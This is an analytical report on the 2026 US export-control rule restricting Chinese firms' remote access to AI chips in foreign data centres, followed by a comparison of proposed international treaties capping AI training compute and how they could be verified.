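A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. A company counts as coming from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments between other countries and transfers within a country. Small orders are not exempt. BIS decides each application on its merits, but it is too early to know how often BIS will grant a licence.

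The National Law Review converted the threshold into common chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s deliver:

- Speed: 758 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Total in a year: 3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 31.6 million seconds = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

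A customer just above the threshold would therefore need about a year to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Matching the estimated training compute of GPT-5 would take nearly seven years.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is low compared with the frontier. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let most companies import more than twice that amount a year without a licence, and in 2024 BIS proposed a cluster threshold of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. The low threshold makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by splitting an order, because a customer that wanted 100,000 H100s would have to rent from more than 130 unconnected data centres.

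Like the Diffusion Rule's quotas, the threshold limits computing speed rather than total computation. On a literal reading, a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a single day would exceed the threshold, although it could do only 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. A company that rented 700 for three years would be below it and could do 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 800 times as much.

The rule is also not entirely clear about whose computing power BIS adds together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. WilmerHale describes the count as including the access of all companies within the rule's scope at that data centre. On that reading, the total is 1,000 H100s and the supplier needs a licence. But the rule's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each start-up is counted separately. A cautious supplier would count all ten together.

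### Linked data centres

A cloud company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several of its own sites. BIS counts access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites can be linked digitally, so they need not be close together. If a cloud company runs ten such sites across Asia and each supplies 100 H100s to Alibaba, BIS counts 1,000 H100s.

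This definition is broader than the cluster definition in the 2024 proposal, which required fast networking between machines. Cloud companies routinely balance inference across sites, and the new definition should cover that.

The definition may cause trouble for companies with many small Chinese customers. If a cloud company's whole network counts as one linked data centre, those customers could together exceed 758 H100s even if none of them is large. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from restricted countries separate from the rest.

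The rule is weaker when the sites belong to different operators. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of 14 unconnected data centres, about 10,600 in all, without any data centre crossing the threshold. Over 90 days, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Splitting the chips up would matter little if the company used them for separate experiments or for inference. Using them for one training run would be less efficient, and the customer's software might arguably turn the sites into linked data centres. But an operator that saw only its own 757 chips would have no obvious way of knowing that they were being used with chips elsewhere.

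### Indirect customers and ultimate parents

The company that rents the chips may not be the one that benefits from them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble therefore extends the rule to data centres that serve a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains or helps to train models for a company from a restricted country, or provides models to it. For example, the supplier of 5,000 H100s in Japan would need a licence if it had reason to know that a Singaporean firm would rent them to train a model for Alibaba.

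The third case, providing models, could cover a good deal of inference. Suppose a Japanese developer rents 20,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells access to its model worldwide, including to a few companies in Shanghai. If the Shanghai customers use perhaps 100 of the chips, counting only those towards the threshold would make more sense than counting all 20,000. But the data centre's operator would have to get that figure from the developer, since it cannot see who queries the model. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this difficulty by not covering access through apps and APIs.

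The ultimate-parent test covers the simpler case of a subsidiary. Spring, the Singaporean company that rented chips in Norway from Nscale, counts as Chinese because ByteDance owns it. The cluster it rented had over 2,000 B200s, or at least 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

A company could instead try to avoid the rule by moving its headquarters or selling a subsidiary. BIS said it wanted to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and it expects data centres to check whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight reads this as a broad view of the ultimate parent that includes control as well as ownership. A Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore but was still run by its founders in Shanghai might therefore be covered.

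The two tests don't match exactly. If a Chinese fund owns 10% of a Brazilian company, a thorough check should reveal the fund, but the company's headquarters and ultimate parent may both be in Brazil. The supplier would then have to judge whether the fund has enough control to matter.

### What a supplier has to ask

The rule depends on what the supplier knows, which under export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier might therefore be tempted to ask as little as possible. To prevent this, BIS expects suppliers to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must presume that the chips are for a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt before going ahead.

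Suppose Aivres wants to sell servers to a data centre in Japan, and the operator says its contracts forbid it to name its tenants. Aivres could not safely deliver the servers without either information about the tenants from another source or a licence.

The rule gives a data centre operator's customers a reason to identify themselves, because an operator that keeps their identities secret may be unable to buy more chips. Earlier proposals for customer checks mostly relied on fines for careless providers. The US rule instead acts on a foreign operator through its chip supplier, which does some of the regulator's work.

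Suppliers must also keep records of the checks, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Without these records, a supplier might find it hard to show, two years after a sale, what the data centre had said about its customers.

### Later changes and the February deadline

Data centres change customers far more often than chips. A supplier might in good faith sell 5,000 H100s to an operator with only European customers, and the operator might take on a Chinese customer a year later. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence.

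That duty falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer, even if they had no part in importing the chips. So that operators know this, suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also notify a company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular destination or recipient.

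Data centres that were already serving customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. The licence must be granted by then, so operators depend partly on how quickly BIS processes applications.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That would be serious for a growing cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips, but less so for an operator that has all the chips it wants and a long contract with one Chinese customer. BIS could add such an operator to its trade blacklist, which would also discourage banks and suppliers from dealing with it, but BIS could not switch off the operator's chips.

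### Recommender systems

The new data-centre control has one exception based on how the computing power is used. A supplier needs no licence under this control if the power goes only to a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as TikTok does with videos. BIS considers this use less dangerous than training or running advanced AI models.

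Recommendation systems use a lot of computing power, and without the exception an operator could lose large customers whose work has little to do with frontier AI. The exception also means the rule reflects risk better than a plain count of chips would. But it gives Chinese companies a reason to describe their other work as recommendation, since the same chips can usually do both.

BIS limits the exception to tools designed and used exclusively for recommendations. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. If a shopping site used a language model to write a description for each product it suggested, it would probably not qualify.

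An operator may be able to check such claims from how the chips behave, without reading its customer's data. Occasional checks could miss a customer that recommended videos during the day and trained a language model at night, so the operator would have to monitor the chips continuously.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's second control depends on the chips' destination. A supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users higher than normal in these countries. Exports to roughly 40 other countries already required a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between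 approved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the first five countries.

BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A government could therefore help its data centres by sharing information with Washington, though the rule sets no quota and, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, does not quantify the benefit.

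Recipients based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from this second requirement. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report on the chips. Microsoft could fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one for each delivery. BIS can more easily investigate and fine an American company, which is a reason to treat it differently, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage.

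It does not free them from the first control. Microsoft would need a licence to rent 800 of its H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, as any other provider would. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 100,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it. The 2024 proposal for customer checks would at least have required American cloud companies to identify such a customer.

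### Four units in one rule

Earlier rules mostly chose one unit. The remote-access rule uses four, and each solves a problem that the others leave open.

| Unit | Its part in the rule | In ByteDance's Malaysian plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Brings the deal under American law | 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |
| Data centre | Where BIS counts the computing power and expects customer checks | Aolani's cluster |
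| Corporate group | Connects a subsidiary with its ultimate parent | ByteDance and its subsidiaries |
| Home country | Decides whether the customer counts | China |

Unlike a national quota, the new rule applies because the user is Chinese, which is what worries the United States. If the chips are B200s, they total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold. A supplier that has not yet delivered them would need a licence both because ByteDance is the user and because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the cluster was serving ByteDance before 19 November, Aolani needs a licence by February to continue.

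The rule combines several units, so a mistake about any one of them can defeat it. The supplier must recognise the chip as controlled, know which sites are linked, trace the customer's owners and find out where the parent has its headquarters. The supplier can easily establish only the first from its own records.

Home country is also a crude measure of danger. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory count equally towards 12 million TPP, while a reckless developer in an unrestricted country doesn't count. BIS can distinguish the hospital group from the laboratory when it considers an application, but the rule is about geopolitical rivalry and sets no safety standard for anyone's models.

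### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS controls exports, and for years it said that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud company ships nothing to its customer, who receives only the results of a computation while the chips stay where they are.

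Congress considered changing the law through the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through the cloud. The bill had some support from both parties but has not become law. BIS supported it, apparently assuming it needed the extra power. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

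The parts differ in strength. A supplier that ships a chip is exporting it in the ordinary sense, and export controls have long depended partly on how the recipient will use the goods. Requiring a licence for chips that will serve a Chinese customer is therefore a fairly small step, which BIS calls "a logical extension of existing controls".

A later change of customer is a harder case. BIS can argue that it is still regulating the use of an American product, and that its regulations already treat some changes within a foreign country as transfers. The operator would argue that it transferred nothing and only provided what BIS's own guidance described as a service.

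The 90-day deadline for existing services looks weakest. If an operator bought its chips legally and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, there is no new shipment and no change of use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition would require such an operator to get a licence. The rule also does not define "significant" computing power for this purpose, although BIS presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

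BIS also claims that some arrangements were already illegal before the new rule. It says the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 control "has never been limited only" to chips shipped to the Chinese company itself. BIS reads the phrase as also covering a shipment if the Chinese company directly or indirectly bought the chips, or uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke the control under this reading should report themselves.

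The older control has no TPP threshold, so the two rules can lead to different results. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, the rental is below 12 million TPP but above 50% of the data centre. If it has 10,000 and rents 4,000 to that company, the rental is well above 12 million TPP but below 50%. Spring accounted for most of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but that does not show whether Spring used more than half of the Norwegian data centre.

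Morrison Foerster calls these statements about the past "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through third countries. The critics seem to have the better argument, because a company that read the 2014 guidance, the 2025 warning about red flags and the bill before Congress could reasonably have concluded that ordinary renting was legal. BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible, but the government would have had less need for a new law if that reading had been obvious.

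The claim is awkward for existing operators. To keep serving a Chinese customer, they must apply for a licence, and in doing so they may reveal that the customer has used most of the data centre since 2024. An operator that disputed BIS's view would also be arguing with the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

Other countries may also object to the rule's reach. In the Norwegian case, the operator is British, the customer is Singaporean and the customer's parent is Chinese. The United States bases its claim on the American technology in the chips, because it can't rely on its territory or on the nationality of any of these companies. The rule also reaches further than US export rules usually do. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts are normally exempt, but the remote-access rule removes that exemption for anyone who knows the product will end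 up in a prohibited use.

In its announcement, the US export-control agency, BIS (2026), said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

### Doubts about enforcement

A data centre with 758 H100s needs less than 1 MW, far too little for satellites to find it reliably, so BIS will mostly depend on suppliers' records, tips and operators' own statements. If an existing site orders no new chips, it may not have a supplier asking questions.

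Operators may not know the answers either, especially the landlords of shared sites. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, wanted Malaysia to set up a confidential reporting system that would identify affected sites without revealing commercial secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A supplier in California might not have access to such a system, but it must obtain the information before it delivers.

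Earlier in November, Nvidia introduced a cruder check of its own, telling data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The condition resembles BIS's 50% test, but meeting it does not satisfy the new rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than six times the 12 million TPP threshold.

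BIS can put pressure on governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements, giving the country a worse status under US export controls or blacklisting the companies involved. These threats could push governments to introduce customer checks, as Heim and colleagues had hoped, though a country with no law ready would take time to comply. Malaysia's data-centre bill, for example, may well not reach Parliament until after the February deadline.

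### Malaysia's response

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, says Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times reported on 25 November that projects relying on demand from Chinese AI companies were at risk.

The government has nonetheless accepted the rule in public. CNA reported that trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators on 18 November to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted Washington to explain how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. The ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*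 (2026). Later that month, Johari reminded operators that the rule was already in force, although the ministry was still waiting for answers and had issued no formal notice.

The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, was equally cooperative, saying "We will comply" in a 25 November interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He expected demand to stay strong because Western companies dominate Malaysia's large cloud sites and mostly use the capacity themselves. Many of those sites should not need the new import licences because of the exemption for American recipients.

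CIMB's estimate supports his view that the damage to the whole economy would be limited. In its worst case, data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed, which would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The loss would be much more severe for an operator that had built its business around one Chinese tenant.

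The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, after which it will have less than a month to revise the rule before existing services need licences. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main issues for industry.

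## Every large cluster worldwide: proposed treaties with compute caps

The US remote-access rule restricts what Chinese companies can rent but leaves American developers free to train models of any size, whereas a treaty could bind both. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles with a commentary on each. The team fears that ASI built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, and thinks the halt might have to last decades.

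The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible. Its Executive Council would start with those two members, and either could veto a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds. States would sign the agreement, but its limits would apply to the training runs and clusters on their territory.

### What the draft bans and allows

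| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval |
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Running existing models | Allowed, but large clusters must be in monitored facilities |

The main ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. On the earlier assumptions, that much compute costs about $1.4 million in rented H100s. Scher and colleagues say that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to allow for better algorithms.

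The lower limit for existing models deals with published weights. States cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, but they can forbid large changes to it. The hypothetical German company that trained an American model for another 35 days would exceed this limit by a factor of 120. The draft does not say whether several smaller runs on one model count together toward the limit, although each run above 10²² FLOP would need its own approval.

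A developer would have to hand over its training code and data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. They would allow only training methods from an approved list, and the Technical Body could later pause the run. A run just above 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, so a university in Portugal might need American and Chinese approval for a fairly ordinary project. The Technical Body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

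The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build ASI, so a state that discovered such a run would not have to prove the developer's intent.

### Sixteen H100s

A cluster counts as large if it has more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100 chips, which have 1,280 GB in total and cost around $500,000 in 2025. Rahman recommends the same limit. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips exceeds it. Chips in the same building count together even if no network connects them, so an operator could not avoid the limit by splitting a site into separate networks, as it could have under the American proposal of 2024.

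With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the main ban in about five years:

- Speed: 16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 156 million seconds, or 5.0 years

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, which makes training about two and a half times as fast.

| Training compute | 16-bit, 40% of peak | 8-bit, 50% of peak |
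|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on new models) | 5 years | 2 years |

An unmonitored group of 16 H100s is therefore poorly suited to breaking the main ban, but it could break the ban on further training in a few months. Rahman's simulation also suggests that a rich developer could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP by combining many sites of this size, so the cluster limit needs other controls to support it.

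### Collecting and watching the chips

Each state would have 120 days to find every large cluster on its territory and bring it into a monitored facility. An appendix to the draft treaty conflicts with this by giving a slower timetable. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. The slower timetable seems more realistic, and it would also secure most chips early because most of them are in relatively few facilities.

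Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay in place and keep serving customers under supervision, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared facility and use it remotely. Each state would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

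Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and the operators' own records to check that nobody was training a banned model. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it produced the same result. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that most verification methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre can count chips today, while a secure way for chips to report their own location still needs development.

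One of their methods is compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the unverified chip-hours must be too few for a banned run. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, so with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to verify 99% of the chip-hours to rule out even one banned run. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in their audits of research compute would leave enough unverified compute for six such runs.

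Slowing the connections between chips would be simpler. For example, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow link would be enough for inference but not for training across the whole site. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft regulates inference more lightly because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance ASI research much by themselves. They added that if models could automate a substantial part of AI development, states would have to control inference too, with more invasive checks. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were proposing limits on which models companies could use for AI research. A treaty negotiated now would probably need a stricter rule on inference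 than the 2025 draft.

### Why the draft restricts research

A compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep capabilities equally constrained, the cluster limit would have to fall as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then be monitoring home computers, which the researchers consider wrong and impractical.

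Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. A completely different approach to AI might need few or no specialised chips.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. This line would be at least as hard to draw as the one around capabilities research in proposals to cap a firm's research share, and researchers who crossed it could face criminal penalties.

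American and Chinese officials would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. This might be feasible for the leading companies, which employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much less reliable against a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware.

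Since 1946, US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private industry. Courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A ban on publishing better training algorithms would affect far more people and could raise the question again.

### Thresholds in other proposals

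Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four set thresholds: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), which proposes a global "Compute Pause Button". The next table separates limits on total training compute from limits on computing speed, and converts speeds into H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

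| Proposal | Ban: training compute | Ban: speed | Licence or monitoring: training compute | Licence or monitoring: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | No figure | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

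The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 15 times the estimate for GPT-5, so they would license models of GPT-5's size. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to train another model that large, but a company could still run GPT-5 because the ban applies to training.

The speed limits add a delay. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at the lower limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues would need nearly eight years, so their speed limit would usually stop a developer long before the limit on total compute did, unless the developer could combine several clusters.

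The figure for the Pause Button is less certain than it appears in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe it as a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny in other regulatory proposals. They emphasise building limits into the hardware, such as chips that stop working once they have used up their licence or that cannot connect to chips outside a fixed group. They admit that some of these mechanisms are not ready.

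They also suggest a way to keep a threshold up to date. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests, and an expert panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. This makes sense as a correction for better algorithms, but each reduction makes violations harder to detect.

### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors must stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find any existing chips that states or companies have hidden.

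They think the checks on monitored facilities would still work at low thresholds, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. If tracking failed, states could halt production. A secret chip factory would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break the rules, but it would still be easier to find than the hidden clusters it supplied.

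Finding hidden clusters becomes impractical first, because the number of buildings to check grows as the sites get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary American businesses also have loads similar to that smaller figure. An operator could hide even a large load from the electricity company by generating its own power.

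A state could expect to see a cluster at Aguirre's speed limit of 100,000 H100s by satellite. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10,000 is right at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect. Both proposals' licensing thresholds and MIRI's limit are well below that. For clusters that small, a treaty would depend on sales records, informants and the cooperation of national police.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100s for a month today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, 10,000 H100s could do the same work after just over two years, and satellites might miss the site. This is the best technical argument for MIRI's limits on research, although it holds only if governments could enforce those limits.

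The search for old chips would matter most when the treaty began. If states tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could only shrink as its chips aged and broke. The analysis does not cover how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement or respond to a violation.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear safeguards already work at several levels, from countries to individual facilities. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 member states, and those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agrees detailed inspection rules with each country. Its inspectors visit declared facilities, of which there are more than 700, and check the operators' accounts of their nuclear material. Over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals help them notice if someone moves the material between visits.

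Under MIRI's draft treaty, as under nuclear safeguards, the state makes the promise and inspectors go to the facility, but they count chips instead of uranium or plutonium. The draft adds rules on training runs, because the same chips can train a banned model or serve a permitted one. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model may also fall every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes.

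Nuclear inspections took far longer to develop than the 120 days MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding in 1957.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also works through declared sites. Its members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most of them were destroyed. Governments also had to apply the convention to private companies, which the United States did with a 1998 law. A state that signed an AI treaty would need similar laws to control its cloud companies and developers.

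The convention also lets a member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. MIRI's draft includes a similar provision, giving the host 24 hours to grant access and allowing at most 20 such inspections per country each year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the chemical convention, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the council. To compensate for these vetoes, the draft lets American and Chinese intelligence agencies run independent checks and gives them all the information the Technical Body collects. A veto would also look suspicious, but it would still keep inspectors out of the site.

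Arms-control treaties have failed too. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure with artificial superintelligence would be comparable to a large nuclear war, so their draft treaty makes leaving much harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, disable its large clusters or hand them to the coalition.

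### Licensing through an international agency

Belfield would let frontier training continue with approval from national regulators. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries followed them. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology it oversees, for example by helping poorer countries get computing power and trained staff.

A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country outside the agreement could not rely on a stockpile for long, because newer chips would soon surpass it. The agreement resembles Heim and colleagues' proposal to sell chips only to countries that require customer checks, but it also covers the safety of training. Chip makers and the largest buyers would record each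 sale in a register, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies could be enough to start it.

Belfield discusses an alternative in which an international organisation certifies whole countries, the way aviation authorities audit one another's safety systems. The International AI Agency would instead monitor individual firms and clusters, which should give it better information but would require more intrusive access.

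Critics of the nuclear comparison have said that governments disagree about the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models can produce evidence about the danger, that training needs large and visible equipment, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The point about equipment is convincing for the largest training runs but applies much less to models whose weights are already public. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would make less sense if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for huge data centres.

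The scheme could begin without China, and Belfield expects it to, because of American fears of espionage and Chinese anger over export controls. That makes it easier to negotiate than MIRI's agreement, but the agency would have no inspectors in the country with the second-strongest AI industry. Countries that depend on imports might also resent a club that decides who may buy chips.

### Political will and a path in stages

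In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about artificial superintelligence to stop pursuing it. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. But experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction, and governments that do not believe such an estimate will not accept the treaty's burdens.

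The draft comes with a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the inspection methods.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
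5. States work on the problems that make ASI dangerous.
6. They build it safely once they have solutions.

The first two stages would be useful even if the others never happened. A government that knew where its rival's largest clusters were could more easily judge any later proposal, and neither country would have to give up a planned model.

The team rejects a halt by one country because a rival would soon catch up. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere reached the frontier. If so, the other countries matter nearly as much as the United States and China, but the draft gives them no vote on the Executive Council.

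### Secrets, lost benefits and concentrated power

States have long resisted foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union's objections to on-site inspection delayed arms-control agreements, and in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would protect secrets by forbidding inspectors to take data away and by relying more on automatic monitoring at military sites. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a military site is also where a government would be most likely to hide a banned project.

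The economic cost would be high. The team accepts that its plan would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending America's technological lead and hurting industry and financial markets, but argues that people could keep using existing models and that specialised AI could still improve. A ban would also free many research chips to serve customers. As with a cap on research, though, developers might have to cut prices to find enough demand.

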